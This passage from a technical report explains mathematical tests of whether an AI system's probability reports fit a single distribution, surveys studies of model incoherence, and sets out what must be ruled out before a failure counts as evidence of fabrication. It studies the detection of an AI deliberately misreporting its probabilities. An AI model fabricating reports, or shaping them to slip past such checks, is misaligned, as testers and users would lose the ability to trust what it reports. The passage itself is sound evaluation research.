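At q = 0.10 this is −0.15, so the set fails. At q = 0.15 it is +0.15, so the set passes even though no distribution fits it. The test accepts any q from 0.125 upwards, but a distribution can fit the set only if q is at least 1/6.

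A failure also gives the bettor a Dutch book that is easy to verify. A package of $2.25 in cash, two tickets on each pair, and an obligation to pay $2 for each wet city is worth (number of wet cities − 1.5)² dollars. A square is never negative, so we know the package is never worth less than zero without checking the atoms. Yet at q = 0.10 its price is 2.25 + 0.60 − 3.00 = −$0.15, so the system would pay someone to take it. The same argument works for 50 events, where an ordinary Dutch book could be very hard to check.

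### Five events that pass in threes

The moment matrix can find conflicts that small groups miss. Take five events, each with a reported probability of 0.5, and suppose that the system reports 0.175 for every pair. Each triple is coherent, because 0.175 is more than 1/6. So is each group of four, for which the limit is also 1/6. But the variance of the number of events that happen would be

$$5(0.25)+20(0.175-0.25)=-0.25.$$

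If the system raises every pair to 0.19, the variance becomes +0.05. The set now passes both the triple check and the moment matrix test, but it is still incoherent.

The matching argument for three cities also gives the exact limit here, 0.20. However five events turn out, at least four of the ten pairs match. The fewest matches come from a split into two and three, which gives one matching pair on one side and three on the other. The ten matching probabilities, 2*q* each, must therefore add up to at least 4, so *q* is at least 0.20. Giving equal weight to the 20 atoms in which two or three events happen achieves *q* = 0.20.

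*Bernoulli Correlations and Cut Polytopes* shows that when every event has probability 0.5, the coherent pairwise reports are exactly the weighted averages of splits like these. Each split divides the events into two sides and corresponds to a corner of the set of possible correlations. Half the time, everything on one side happens and nothing on the other does, and the rest of the time it is the reverse.

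The gap between 0.1875, where the variance reaches zero, and 0.20 arises because the number of events that happen is a whole number, while its average is 2.5. The number is therefore always at least 0.5 away from its average, so its variance is at least 0.25. The moment matrix does not encode this whole-number constraint, so it allows any variance that is not negative. The same reasoning explains the gap with three cities.

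The table gives the lowest pair probability that each test accepts when every single probability is 0.5 and all pairs are equal.

| Number of events | Every pair | Every triple | Moment matrix | Exact limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 0.1667 | 0.1250 | 0.1667 |
| 5 | 0 | 0.1667 | 0.1875 | 0.2000 |
| 21 | 0 | 0.1667 | 0.2375 | 0.2381 |

As the number of events grows, the triple check misses more inconsistencies, while the moment matrix test becomes almost exact for symmetrical sets like this one. If the 21 events were independent, each pair would have a joint probability of 0.25. A system that understated every pair's probability by 1.5 percentage points would fail the moment matrix test, although every triple would pass by a wide margin. The moment matrix test is therefore well suited to detecting a small bias across many joint probabilities.

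The tester can also measure how far the reports are from passing. This distance is never larger than the true incoherence distance, because every coherent set passes. With five events and each pair reported at 0.175, changing each report by 0.0063 is enough to pass the moment matrix test, but restoring coherence takes changes of 0.0125. Dragonevskiy proves that a Euclidean correction is still guaranteed to reduce squared error under a relaxation, provided the set of passing reports is closed and convex. Moving the reports to the nearest passing set is therefore useful even if that set is still incoherent.

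### Unasked pairs and higher levels

The tester rarely asks about every pair, so some entries of the moment matrix are unknown. A *semidefinite programme* searches for values of these entries, within their Fréchet bounds, that give the matrix no negative eigenvalues. If no such values exist, the reports are incoherent. Semidefinite programmes resemble linear ones but can include this eigenvalue condition, and standard software can solve them to any chosen precision in polynomial time.

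Reports can pass more easily when some entries are unknown. For the ten towns, the tester has asked about only ten of the 45 pairs, and the semidefinite test misses the conflict. It would do so even if the system reported that the first and last towns are never wet together. The test treats each town as an arrow and the correlation between two towns as the cosine of the angle between their arrows. Neighbouring towns have a correlation of 0.9, so their arrows are about 26 degrees apart. Seven turns of that size are enough to reverse an arrow, and the road has nine, so the first and last arrows can point in opposite directions. Checking triples with shared unknowns catches this conflict but misses the one among the five events at 0.175, so it makes sense to put the triple conditions and the eigenvalue condition into one programme.

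The *Lasserre hierarchy*, which Jean Bernard Lasserre introduced in 2001, strengthens the test systematically. The moment matrix above is its first level. The second level adds a row and a column for every pair of events, so an entry can be the probability of up to four events happening together. The third level adds every triple, and so on. Most of the new entries are unknown, but entries that refer to the same combination of events must be equal. With *n* events, level *n* is exact, but its matrix has as many rows as there are atoms.

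The second level rejects the three-city reports at q = 0.15. The package from the exact test consists of a dollar in cash plus a ticket on each pair, minus a dollar for each wet city. The reports imply a price of −$0.05 for this package. The package is always worth either 0 or 1, so its value equals its square. The second level covers squares of expressions involving pairs, so it requires the package's price to be at least zero.

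Five events with pairs at 0.19 also pass the second level and fail only at the third. Ruling them out requires showing that (*S* − 2)(*S* − 3) is never negative, where *S* is the number of events that happen. This is obvious because *S* is a whole number, but writing the product as a sum of squares takes expressions that involve three events at once. With 50 events, the first three levels need matrices with 51, 1,276 and 20,876 rows, so the third is already a very demanding calculation.

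*Understanding as No-Arbitrage* mentions an earlier proposal to treat sets of numbers that pass such a level as the beliefs of a reasoner with limited computing power. On that view, reports that fail only at a high level would be a poor basis for accusing a system of fabrication, since an honest system might also miss the conflict.

### Finding the conflict, and what each test costs

When a large set fails, the tester still has to find a small conflicting group. Removing reports one at a time takes 1,275 tests for 1,275 reports. QuickXplain, a faster method used by He and colleagues, repeatedly splits the set in half and searches each half while taking the other into account, because the conflict may include reports from both. The number of tests is roughly proportional to the size of the conflict times the logarithm of the size of the set, which suggests about 60 tests for six conflicting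 reports among 1,275. To judge whether claims are consistent, He and colleagues use a language model, which makes mistakes. A tester who has probabilities can use any of the computed tests instead.

The table compares the tests for 50 events, assuming the AI is asked about single events and pairs. The conflicts it lists are the examples above: three cities with pair probabilities of 0.10 or 0.15, five events with pair probabilities of 0.175 or 0.19, and the ten towns.

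| Test | Size for 50 events | Conflicts it catches | Conflicts it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every pair | 1,225 pairs, four conditions each | A pair outside its Fréchet bounds | All the listed examples |
| Every triple, using reported pairs only | Up to 19,600 triples | Three cities at 0.10 and 0.15 | Five events at 0.175 and 0.19; ten towns |
| Triples with shared unknowns | 156,800 unknown weights | Three cities at 0.10 and 0.15; ten towns | Five events at 0.175 and 0.19 |
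| Moment matrix | 51 rows | Three cities at 0.10; five events at 0.175 | Three cities at 0.15; five events at 0.19; ten towns |
| Second Lasserre level | 1,276 rows, at least 249,900 unknowns | All the listed examples except five events at 0.19 | Five events at 0.19 |
| Exact test, tree-like groups of five | 512 unknown weights | Every conflict among the questions asked | None, but it excludes questions across distant groups |
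| Exact test, any questions | About $10^{15}$ weights, or column generation with no useful time limit | Every conflict among the questions asked | None, if it finishes |

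## How often current AI systems fail

AI systems often fail joint tests even when nobody has told them to deceive. Incoherent answers can therefore suggest fabrication only if they are more incoherent than the same system's usual answers to similar questions, so a tester needs to know that usual level. In the measurements so far, most of them from 2026, it ranges from almost perfect coherence to nearly as bad as answering 50% to everything. The studies also measure incoherence in different ways, so their numbers can be compared only within a study.

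### Fifteen models on the full test

Andrews and Sarkar put their 14 questions about a stock's next daily return to 15 models, including Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.5 Flash and several open-weight models. The sample was two stocks on each of 50 trading days between August and December 2025, and they asked every question in a fresh session.

The average profit that a bettor could guarantee per dollar staked ranged from 0.0021 for GPT-OSS-120B to 0.1994 for Mistral Small 3.2, almost a hundred times as much. A system that answered 50% to all 14 questions would give a bettor a sure profit of 0.25 per ticket, because the bettor could sell it a ticket on each of the four bins, collect $2 and pay out $1. Mistral Small 3.2's average was about 80% of that.

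Andrews and Sarkar also used GPT-OSS-120B for their experiments on question format, because early tests suggested that it was unusually coherent. It was the best of the 15 models, but the guaranteed profit still reached half a cent in 15 of the 100 cases. It ranked above larger and newer models, which suggests that coherence on this test doesn't simply follow general ability. However, the models ran at their providers' default reasoning settings, which may explain some of the differences.

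Accuracy varied much less, with average Brier scores ranging from 0.1966 to 0.2157. Daily returns are hard to predict. A forecaster who ignored the data and gave every bin 25% each day, adding the bins' probabilities for the other events, would score 0.2143 whatever the market did, slightly better than the least accurate model.

The two rankings still mostly agreed, with a rank correlation of 0.914 (1 would mean an identical order). Coherence also separated the models more clearly than Brier score did. Of the 105 pairs of models, 101 had a statistically clear difference in guaranteed profit, and 32 had one in Brier score.

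Part of the correlation is arithmetic, which limits what it shows. The system that answers 50% to everything has a Brier score of 0.25. Moving its answers to the nearest coherent set, 25% for each bin, improves the score to 0.2143 without adding any information about the stock. Incoherence itself adds error, so very incoherent models will tend to look less accurate even if they have just as much information. Some of the models may also have seen the outcomes in training, which could inflate their measured accuracy.

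### More links, more failures

Andrews and Sarkar then asked GPT-OSS-120B about two stocks at once. Besides the 14 questions about each stock, they asked about all 16 combinations of bins, such as stock A landing in its lowest bin and stock B in its highest. Including the combinations raised the guaranteed profit by 0.0024 on average (95% confidence interval 0.0020 to 0.0030), which is more than the model's average guaranteed profit in the single-stock test.

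Some increase was likely, since extra questions can never reduce the distance from coherence. For a fairer comparison, Andrews and Sarkar kept the number of questions the same. They built pairs of sets, each with four questions about stock A's bins and four about combinations. In the "linked" sets, the four combinations divided a single bin of stock A according to where stock B landed, so their probabilities had to add up to the one reported for that bin. In the "dispersed" sets, each combination belonged to a different bin and only had to be no more probable than that bin. The guaranteed profit was 0.00097 higher on average for the linked sets. A similar comparison using one stock across two days gave a difference of 0.0021.

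This doesn't necessarily mean the model reasons worse about linked events, because a mismatch too small to break an upper limit can still break an equation. A failure rate measured on loosely linked questions is the wrong baseline for a question set with many equations.

### Coherent parts, incoherent whole

A product that looks like one assistant may pass different questions to different models. Kotawala proved that coherent components guarantee a coherent whole if and only if no constraint between components rules out any combination of their coherent answers.

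If every combination lies in the coherent polytope for the full set of questions, nothing the components report can fall outside it. If some combination lies outside, each component can report its own part of that combination, and the answers will be coherent separately but incoherent together.

For example, suppose one component reports the chance of rain in Paris and another reports the chance of no rain. Any number from 0 to 1 is coherent on its own, so the possible pairs of reports fill a square. A pair is coherent only if its two numbers add up to 1. These pairs form a diagonal of the square, so almost every pair in the square is incoherent. If the second component instead reports on an event with no logical connection to Paris's weather, every pair is coherent.

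The theorem shows that failures are possible but not how common they are, so Kotawala ran an experiment. The groups of linked questions came from Paleka and colleagues' benchmark and from Polymarket, a prediction market. Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.4-mini, GPT-5.4-nano and Llama-3.3-70B each gave eight probabilities per question. Kotawala averaged these and moved each model's averages to the nearest coherent set, so that every model was coherent on every group. Kotawala then randomly chose which model's answer to use for each question. Four draws per group produced 1,876 assembled groups.

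| Link between the questions | Assembled groups | Share that were incoherent |
|---|---|---|
| Partition | 268 | 94% |
| Negation | 536 | 66% |
| Disjunction | 536 | 43% |
| Conjunction | 536 | 33% |

The figure for negation understates how often pairs that mixed two models failed. Both questions in a pair go to the same model a quarter of the time, and those pairs have to pass, so nearly nine in ten of the mixed pairs must have failed. Conjunctions and disjunctions failed less often because their probabilities only had to fall within a range, given by the Fréchet bounds.

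These shares count any distance above zero, however small, so they don't show how far the groups were from coherence. The rerun with stronger models (Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 with its reasoning turned off, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Llama-4-Maverick) covered only partitions. The share of incoherent groups rose slightly, to 97.8%, but the average Euclidean distance fell from 0.118 to 0.072, so the stronger models disagreed with one another by less. Only 43% of the groups were more than 0.05 from coherence, and 26% were more than 0.10 from it.

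Kotawala also derived how large the mismatch should be. Let $v_j$ be the variance of the models' answers to question *j*. For a partition with *m* outcomes, or a negation pair with *m* = 2, the average squared distance over all random assignments is

$$\frac{v_1+v_2+\dots+v_m}{m}.$$

Suppose that one model gives rain 0.6 and no rain 0.4, and another gives 0.7 and 0.3. Half the assignments use one model for both answers and are coherent. The other half add up to 0.9 or 1.1, and each is a squared distance of 0.005 from coherence, so the average is 0.0025. The formula gives the same number, because each question's variance is 0.0025. In the experiment, the observed averages were within 7% of the predictions for partitions, negations and disjunctions, and 17% below the prediction for conjunctions. (For the last two, the formula needs an extra factor of about a half, because a mismatch in one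 direction does no harm.)

The problem is smaller with a single model, but it remains. Kotawala repeated the experiment with four separate runs of Claude Haiku 4.5, again correcting each run before mixing them. The average distance was between 0.019 and 0.058, depending on the type of link, or 22% to 60% of the distance with four different models. Anyone who tests one system in separate sessions is in a similar situation.

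A real product also wouldn't divide its work at random. When a model chose which of the four should answer each question, the average distance across 20 partitions fell from 0.231 to 0.113, but all 20 were still incoherent. In another experiment, each component first saw only its own outcome. It then saw every outcome, the other components' first answers, and the rule that the probabilities must add up to 1. The average distance fell from 0.519 to 0.298, but every partition was still incoherent. Having a strong reasoning model question the others and submit the final numbers did work. It produced no incoherent sets in 200 attempts and used about 6.7 model calls per question.

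A product can fail a joint test even if every component reports honestly, because its answers may not come from a single belief state. An outside tester often can't tell how many models are involved.

### Reasoning about something unknown

*Latent Coherence* (October 2026) tested seven newer models on the law of total probability. If *z* stands for the possible states of something unknown, this law requires

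$$P(X)=\sum_z P(z)\,P(X\mid z).$$

In one item, three news sources, including a newspaper, report on whether a textile plant will close, and the model sees each source's track record. In separate calls, the model estimates four probabilities. The correct values are 0.307 that the plant will close, 0.258 that the newspaper is careful, 0.114 that the plant will close if the newspaper is careful, and 0.374 that it will close if the newspaper is careless. They fit together because 0.258 × 0.114 + 0.742 × 0.374 = 0.307.

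Every model answered the same 1,590 prompts. The measure was the gap, in log-odds, between the probability a model gave directly and the one implied by its other answers. Log-odds are the natural logarithm of *p*/(1 − *p*). A gap of 0.1 is about 2.5 percentage points when the probability is near 50%, and less near 0 or 100%.

| Model | Average gap | Average gap on the hardest items | Reasoning tokens per answer |
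|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.08 | 0.16 | 400 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.12 | 0.23 | 500 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 0.15 | 0.31 | 16,900 |
| Grok 4.7 | 0.21 | 0.37 | 7,200 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.26 | 0.64 | 4,400 |
| GLM 5.3 | 0.26 | 0.44 | 6,700 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.37 | 0.80 | 1,100 |

For the top two models, the average gap was less than two percentage points. The hardest items involved a claim with several parts, all of which had to be true, and described the reliability of the evidence only in words such as "almost always correct". On the simpler synthetic items that stated every probability, no model's average gap exceeded 5.5 percentage points.

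The same models did well on a simpler check of whether their probabilities for the possible states of the unknown add up to 1. The median error was at most 0.02 for every model. This check alone would have shown little difference between GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Haiku 5.5.

Longer reasoning was not associated with greater coherence. The two most coherent models reasoned the least, and when a rewording led a model to reason longer about the same item, its gap was no smaller on average. The comparison within each model is better evidence, because the models differ in many other ways and did not all run at the same effort setting.

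Within each model, larger gaps went with larger errors in the direct answer, with rank correlations between 0.40 and 0.62. But the gap did not show which answer to distrust. When Gemini 3.8 Flash was badly inconsistent, its direct answer was usually worse than the one implied by its other reports. For Claude Haiku 5.5 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, the implied answer was usually worse. The direction of the gap also varied. Haiku's direct answers tended to be higher than its other answers implied, and Gemini's tended to be lower. An inconsistency in one direction is therefore not, by itself, a sign that someone has pushed the answers that way.

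### How the probability is read

Li and colleagues (September 2026) compared Jev's probabilities with the first-token and stated probabilities of Qwen3.8-27B on 480 pairs, each made up of a label and its negation. The pairs came from 100 items about whether one sentence follows from another and 60 about the findings of medical papers.

| | Jev | Qwen, first token | Qwen, stated |
|---|---|---|---|
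| Average distance of the pair's total from 100%, in points | 6.4 | 29.3 | 12.2 |
| Pairs off by more than 10 points | 19.0% | 66.5% | 11.9% |
| Pairs with "yes" more likely for both | 31 | 4 | 47 |
| Pairs with "no" more likely for both | 1 | 196 | 10 |

Which system fails less often depends on what counts as a failure. Jev had errors of more than 10 points more often than Qwen's stated probabilities did, but its average error was about half as large. Qwen's stated probabilities were usually close to consistent but occasionally far off.

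The baseline also depends on how uncertain the questions are. When Jev's probability for a label was within 20 points of 50%, the total for the pair was off by 14.2 points on average. When it was at least 40 points away from 50%, the average error fell to 1.8 points. With Qwen's first-token probabilities, the error barely changed, going from 29.6 points to 27.2. A tester who collects Jev's baseline on easy questions and then asks about uncertain ones would see its inconsistency rise sharply even if its honesty hadn't changed.

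Dies and colleagues estimated probabilities from models' internal activity and found them close to coherent. This could suggest that models are more consistent internally than in what they write, but the results don't establish it, because the study tested different models on different statements and measured the average adjustment across nine numbers for each pair of statements.

### What has changed since 2024

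The earlier benchmark by Paleka and colleagues ran ten kinds of check on eight language models, testing most of them both with and without step-by-step reasoning. For most models, each check used 200 groups of questions from prediction markets and 300 from news articles. Even o1-mini, then one of the best reasoning models, failed 58% of the negation checks on market questions and 56% of the checks that compared two wordings of the same question.

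The threshold for a failure is stricter near 0% and 100% than in the middle. For an event and its negation, reports of 50% and 59% pass even though they add up to 109%, while reports of 2% and 94% fail with a total of 96%. Some of o1-mini's failures may therefore be off by only a few percentage points.

The strongest models of late 2026 appear to rarely fail checks this simple, at least when the prompt contains the evidence they need. But the studies can't show how much of the difference is due to better models, because the 2024 benchmark used questions about real events whose outcomes weren't yet available to the models, while *Latent Coherence* supplied short records from which a careful reader could calculate the answer.

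The tests have also become stricter: the full test has replaced separate checks, and Kotawala combines answers from several models. A newer system can therefore look no better than older ones because its test is harder.

Paleka and colleagues, like Andrews and Sarkar, found that more coherent models tend to be more accurate. But when Paleka and colleagues adjusted GPT-4o-mini's forecasts to pass one kind of check, the forecasts did not reliably improve on other checks or in accuracy. Matta, Naphade and Zou, in *Rethinking LLM Confidence*, found that common methods of reducing calibration error left logical violations unchanged, and that models gave lower confidence to the logically easier of two questions 31% of the time. These findings are compatible. Better models may be more coherent and more accurate because they are better in general, in which case improving one property directly need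 not improve the other.

### Why simple checks can mislead

In *OptimismBench*, Cho and Koshiyama (2026) ran two further checks on five models in English. The first tested whether a model ever gave a conjunction a higher probability than one of its parts. The second added more and more evidence pointing in one direction to a scenario, and tested whether the model's probability moved in that direction.

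| Model | Conjunction failures | Moves against the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini Flash 3 | 0% | 33.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 33.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0% | 29.2% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 5% | 29.3% |
| Mistral Large | 10% | 27.8% |

Three of these models also took the tests in nine other languages, with similar results. Conjunction failures stayed at or below 15% in every language, while moves against the evidence ranged from 26% to 47%.

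Cho and Koshiyama treat failures of both checks as violations of probability rules, but only failures of the first are necessarily incoherent. A single probability distribution can make an event less likely after evidence that seems to favor it. A model can fail the second check because it disagrees with the tester about what the evidence means, or because it applies its own view unevenly. This is useful to measure, but it should not count as failing a joint realizability test.

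In their main experiment, 16 models estimated the chance of success and, separately, the chance of failure in 60 everyday scenarios, such as whether a student will pass an exam. The two should add up to 100%. The average total ranged from 92.3% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 116.6% for GLM-4.7-flash, and 14 of the 16 models were above 100%. A total above 100% shows only that the model gives too much probability to the two outcomes together. Cho and Koshiyama call it optimism, but swapping the model's answers about success and failure would not change the total.

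This looks inconsistent with the near-perfect totals in *Latent Coherence*, most likely because Cho and Koshiyama's scenarios did not contain enough information to calculate an answer. When they gave a base rate, such as a 25% acceptance rate, every model repeated it and the discrepancy disappeared. Similarly, most models in *Latent Coherence* were more consistent when the prompt gave every number than when it described the evidence in words. DeepSeek V4-Pro was a partial exception, with an average gap of 0.19 on the multi-part claims even when it had all the numbers.

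Strong models therefore do well when they can calculate the answer or when the check accepts a wide range of probabilities, and worse when they have to make a judgement and the check is an exact equation. This is a problem for testers because questions about fabrication will often combine judgement with an exact check, since testers don't need a joint test to catch a system that misstates a number printed in its prompt.

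Ordinary training can change the baseline substantially. Cho and Koshiyama compared the original and chat-tuned versions of several open models. Chat tuning raised the average total for success and failure by 15 to 41 points in all four Llama pairs and lowered it by 6 to 16 points in all five Qwen pairs. A baseline measured on one version of a model may therefore be badly wrong for the next, and an update not meant to affect honesty could make a system look more or less suspicious.

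## Ruling out innocent causes of a failure

A failed joint test shows that no single distribution fits the answers. A tester needs four more premises to conclude that the system fabricated some of them.

1. *The answers really conflict.* The tester has the links between the events right and has recorded what the system actually answered.
2. *The conflict is too large for rounding or random variation.*
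3. *Honest answers would have fitted together better.*
4. *Nothing innocent made these answers worse than the system's usual ones.*

The third premise is the hardest to justify, because nothing guarantees that a system's processing supports a coherent set of numbers. If it supports 60% for rain when the system is asked about rain, and 60% for no rain when the system is asked about no rain, both reports are honest, but they fail the test because they add up to 120%.

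Psychologists who check published research also have to distinguish error from dishonesty. They use the GRIM test to find averages that no data could have produced. If 20 people each give a whole-number rating, the average must be a multiple of 0.05, so a published average of 3.47 is impossible. Crone and Green (2025), in *Tools of the data detective*, conclude that a failure of this test probably reflects carelessness and only rarely dishonesty. They warn that no anomaly by itself establishes misconduct.

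### Recording errors and rounding

The first thing to check is the tester's own measurement setup. In *Understanding as No-Arbitrage*, Dragonevskiy took models' answers from their first-token probabilities, and three faults distorted the results. In one format, a Cyrillic letter that labelled an option matched the first token of the Russian word for "true". This inverted answers, and Dragonevskiy had to discard the first run. A template for reasoning models also used up the token that should have held the answer, and a numbered-choice format gave answers that barely correlated with those from the other formats. A filter that excluded unclear answers caught none of these faults. They showed up as very different probabilities for the same claim in different formats, which a tester might mistake for fabrication.

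Rounding changes each report by at most half a rounding step, so rounding alone can explain a failure exactly when the incoherence distance in the maximum norm is no more than half a step. For example, an honest system that gives each face of a fair die a probability of 1/6 and then rounds can report probabilities that don't sum to 1.

| Rounding step | Report for each face | Total for six faces | Incoherence distance | Limit for rounding |
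|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 17% | 102% | 0.0033 | 0.005 |
| 5 points | 15% | 90% | 0.0167 | 0.025 |
| 10 points | 20% | 120% | 0.0333 | 0.050 |

Rounding error depends on the step the system uses, which may be much coarser than the one the tester requested. Qwen3.8-27B, as noted earlier, used only eight different values in 960 answers. The three-city set with 0.50 for each city and 0.15 for each pair has a distance of 0.0083, which is too large to come from rounding to whole percentages. But all six numbers are multiples of 5 percentage points, and the coherent set with 0.4917 for each city and 0.1583 for each pair rounds to these reports at that step. A tester who sees only multiples of 5 should not treat this failure as evidence of anything beyond rounding.

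### Why averages usually fail the exact test

Averaging several answers to each question reduces random variation, but the averages will usually still fail the exact test, even if the underlying probabilities are coherent. Suppose a system's answers vary around 0.60 for rain and 0.40 for no rain. The tester collects them in separate sessions, so the random errors in the two averages are independent. The averages add up to 1 only if those errors cancel exactly, which almost never happens.

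Kotawala makes the same point about averages of *K* answers in general, though it applies most strongly to exact equations. Where coherence only sets limits, as with the Fréchet bounds, averages will often violate a limit only if the underlying probabilities are close to it. For example, if B always happens when A does, "A and B" has the same probability as A, so random error will put the average for "A and B" above the average for A about half the time.

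Collecting four times as many answers halves the typical error but never removes it, so the tester has to allow for some noise. The result can depend heavily on how much noise the tester allows.

### A test with an assumed noise level

Paleka and colleagues base their allowance on an imaginary honest forecaster. It simulates the world *n* times and reports the share of simulations in which an event happens. If the event's true probability is *p*, the report has a random error with variance *p*(1 − *p*)/*n*. For reports *a* and *b* on an event and its negation, the variances add. The pair passes if

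$$|a+b-1|<\gamma\sqrt{\frac{a(1-a)+b(1-b)}{n}}.$$

The published version adds a small constant under the root to avoid dividing by zero in the violation score. Paleka and colleagues set *n* to 400, and set γ to 2.58 so that the imaginary forecaster would fail 1% of the time. The allowance is then about 9 percentage points when both reports are near 50%, and it shrinks as they approach 0 or 100%.

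The same reasoning applies to other links between probabilities once the tester works out how the errors combine. If a system reports 0.6 for A and 0.5 for "B, given A", it should report 0.30 for "A and B". A report as high as 0.38 still passes, because errors in all three reports contribute to the gap.

The 1% false-alarm rate holds only for the imaginary forecaster. Paleka and colleagues chose *n* to match the strictness of their betting-based test. They did not estimate how much any real system's answers vary, and left that to future work. If an honest system's random errors are twice as large as the formula assumes, it will fail about 20% of negation checks instead of 1%. If they are half as large, the test will miss many contradictions that noise could not plausibly have caused.

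### A test that can run indefinitely

Someone monitoring a deployed system may want to keep testing until the evidence is clear. But rechecking the accumulated results with an ordinary 1% test after every new batch of answers raises the overall chance of a false alarm well above 1%. Kotawala's sequential test avoids this increase.

The test first bounds the error that noise alone could cause. An answer between 0 and 1 has a variance of at most 1/4, so the average of *K* independent answers has a variance of at most 1/(4*K*). Across *m* questions, the expected total squared error is therefore at most *m*/(4*K*). If the underlying averages are coherent, the observed averages are at least as close to the nearest coherent set as they are to the underlying averages. The expected squared Euclidean distance from coherence, $\varepsilon^2$, is then also at most *m*/(4*K*).

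A running score starts at 1. For each new group of linked questions, the tester multiplies it by

$$\exp\!\left(\lambda\Bigl(\varepsilon^2-\frac{m}{4K}\Bigr)-\lambda^2\,\frac{m}{2K}\right),$$

where λ is a positive number, fixed in advance, that controls how strongly each group counts. The last term compensates for the occasional large random error, so that for a coherent system the multiplier averages at most 1. The score then behaves like the wealth of a gambler in a game that offers no advantage. According to a 1939 result by the French mathematician Jean Ville, the chance that such a score *ever* reaches 100 is at most 1%. The tester can therefore stop at any time, or never, without raising the false-alarm rate.

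Kotawala ran the test on four models, with 603 groups of questions each and an alarm at a score of 10,000. Llama-3.3-70B triggered the alarm at group 16, GPT-5.4-nano at group 177 and GPT-5.4-mini at group 422, while Claude Haiku 4.5 never triggered it. The experiment gave none of the models a reason to misreport, so even an alarm with a false-positive rate of one in 10,000 is evidence of persistent incoherence, not of fabrication.

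Passing the test is weak evidence of coherence because the worst-case allowance is so large. Kotawala collected eight answers per question. For an event and its negation, that makes the allowance 1/16, which is equivalent to a total that misses 100% by 35 points. A system whose averages added up to 130% on every such pair would never trigger the alarm. A steady 10-point error would exceed the allowance only if the tester collected more than 100 answers to each question.

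### A failure that disappears

Suppose a tester asks a system about rain in four separate sessions and about no rain in four others. The answers are 0.55, 0.65, 0.60 and 0.68 for rain, and 0.50, 0.38, 0.46 and 0.42 for no rain. The averages, 0.62 and 0.44, add up to 1.06, so they fail the exact test.

Based on the spread of the answers, the total has a standard error (the typical size of its random error) of 0.039. The 0.06 excess is only 1.6 standard errors. With so few answers, a coherent system would miss by at least that much about one time in six, so the failure is not yet evidence of anything.

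Now suppose the tester collects 64 answers to each question, with the same averages and spread. The standard error falls to 0.0096, so the excess is 6.2 standard errors.

| Noise allowance | 4 answers per question | 64 answers per question |
|---|---|---|
| Measured from the system's own answers | Within noise | Beyond noise |
| Paleka and colleagues' setting | Within noise | Within noise |
| Kotawala's worst case | Within noise | Within noise |

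Both published allowances miss the discrepancy at 64 answers because they assume more noise than this system has. When accusing a particular system, it makes more sense to measure its own variation.

A failure usually remains after noise is ruled out, as it did in Andrews and Sarkar's experiment. Kotawala repeated the test that combined answers from several runs of Claude Haiku 4.5, but made the model always choose its most probable next token instead of sampling. The average distance from coherence was still between 0.025 and 0.096, depending on the type of link, and for negations and disjunctions it was larger than with sampling.

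### Limited reasoning and sensitivity to wording

An honest system may give incoherent probabilities because it doesn't notice that two questions are related, or because it notices but gets the arithmetic wrong. Checking coherence is NP-hard in general, but this does little to explain the failures, since systems also fail on links that are much easier to check. The third premise depends on whether this system normally handles links of this kind.

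People have mistaken ordinary inconsistency in language models for lying before. Probes, which are classifiers trained on a model's internal activity, were sometimes better than the model's own answers at telling true statements from false ones, and some suggested that the models were lying. *Cognitive Dissonance* (Liu, Casper and colleagues, 2023) examined these mismatches in two early models, GPT2-XL and GPT-J, on three sets of questions. In most mismatches, either the probe or the model was unsure. Often the model was confident where the probe was uncertain, or each was better on a different subset of questions. In two of the three sets, it was rare for the probe to be confidently right and the model confidently wrong. This was more common in the third set, but so were the probe's own errors.

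Dragonevskiy's results suggest that a tester can't rule out ignorance by taking only confident contradictions seriously. Qwen2.5-7B, an open model from 2024, was almost perfectly coherent about capital cities and people's ages. But when it was asked which of two mountains is higher or which of two rivers is longer, a bettor could typically use its answers to guarantee a profit of $0.43 to $0.48 per dollar staked, close to the maximum of $0.50 for two conflicting reports. A profit that large requires extreme answers, such as 93% for a claim and 93% for its negation. According to Dragonevskiy, the model was unsure of these facts, so its confident contradictions came from ignorance, with no apparent motive.

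Wording can have a similar effect. Dragonevskiy compared a yes/no format in Russian with a true/false format in English. The average guaranteed profit from differences between the two was 0.151 for the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, which corresponds to a gap of about 30 points between two answers about the same claim. It was 0.021 for the 3-billion-parameter version and 0.064 for the 7-billion one, so a larger model was not always more consistent. These are small models, and the figures may not apply to the strongest current systems. But anyone testing a system in two languages or formats needs to know its normal gap between them.

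### Training on authors who disagree

Dragonevskiy proves that a model could be inconsistent across wordings even if it learned its training data perfectly. Language models first learn to predict text through a training objective, negative log-likelihood, that rewards them for giving a high probability to the words that come next.

Suppose two authors each write 500 training texts. Author 1 always asserts some claim, and author 2 always denies it. Author 1 writes 70% of their texts in a formal style and 30% in a casual one, while author 2 does the reverse. Of the 500 formal texts, 350 assert the claim, and of the 500 casual texts, 150 do. A model that predicts this text perfectly gives the claim a probability of 0.70 after a formal question and 0.30 after a casual one.

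Within each style the model is coherent, since it gives the denial 0.30 in the formal style and 0.70 in the casual one. Across styles, a bettor can buy a ticket on the claim for 30 cents, sell one for 70 cents and keep 40 cents whether or not the claim is true. In general, if each author uses their preferred style with probability (1 + ρ)/2, the two prices are

$$\frac{1+\rho}{2}\quad\text{and}\quad\frac{1-\rho}{2},$$

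and the bettor keeps ρ on the two tickets, or ρ/2 per ticket. More data of the same kind, or a larger model, would not close the gap, because the objective never compares the probabilities of one claim in two contexts.

One could object that the model is not being irrational, because in the training texts style really is evidence about who is writing, and therefore about what the author will assert. Dragonevskiy accepts this, but replies that people who use the model as an assistant choose their style freely, so their choice is no evidence of whether a claim is true. On this view, the defect is that training rewards probabilities suited to imitating texts, while users need probabilities suited to answering questions.

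The reply is a convincing criticism of the training objective, although a question's wording can sometimes be real evidence, as when someone asks whether a bridge has "already" collapsed. But for a charge of fabrication, the objection matters more than the reply. The model's processing supports 0.70 in one context and 0.30 in the other, so the model reports honestly both times, and the third premise is false.

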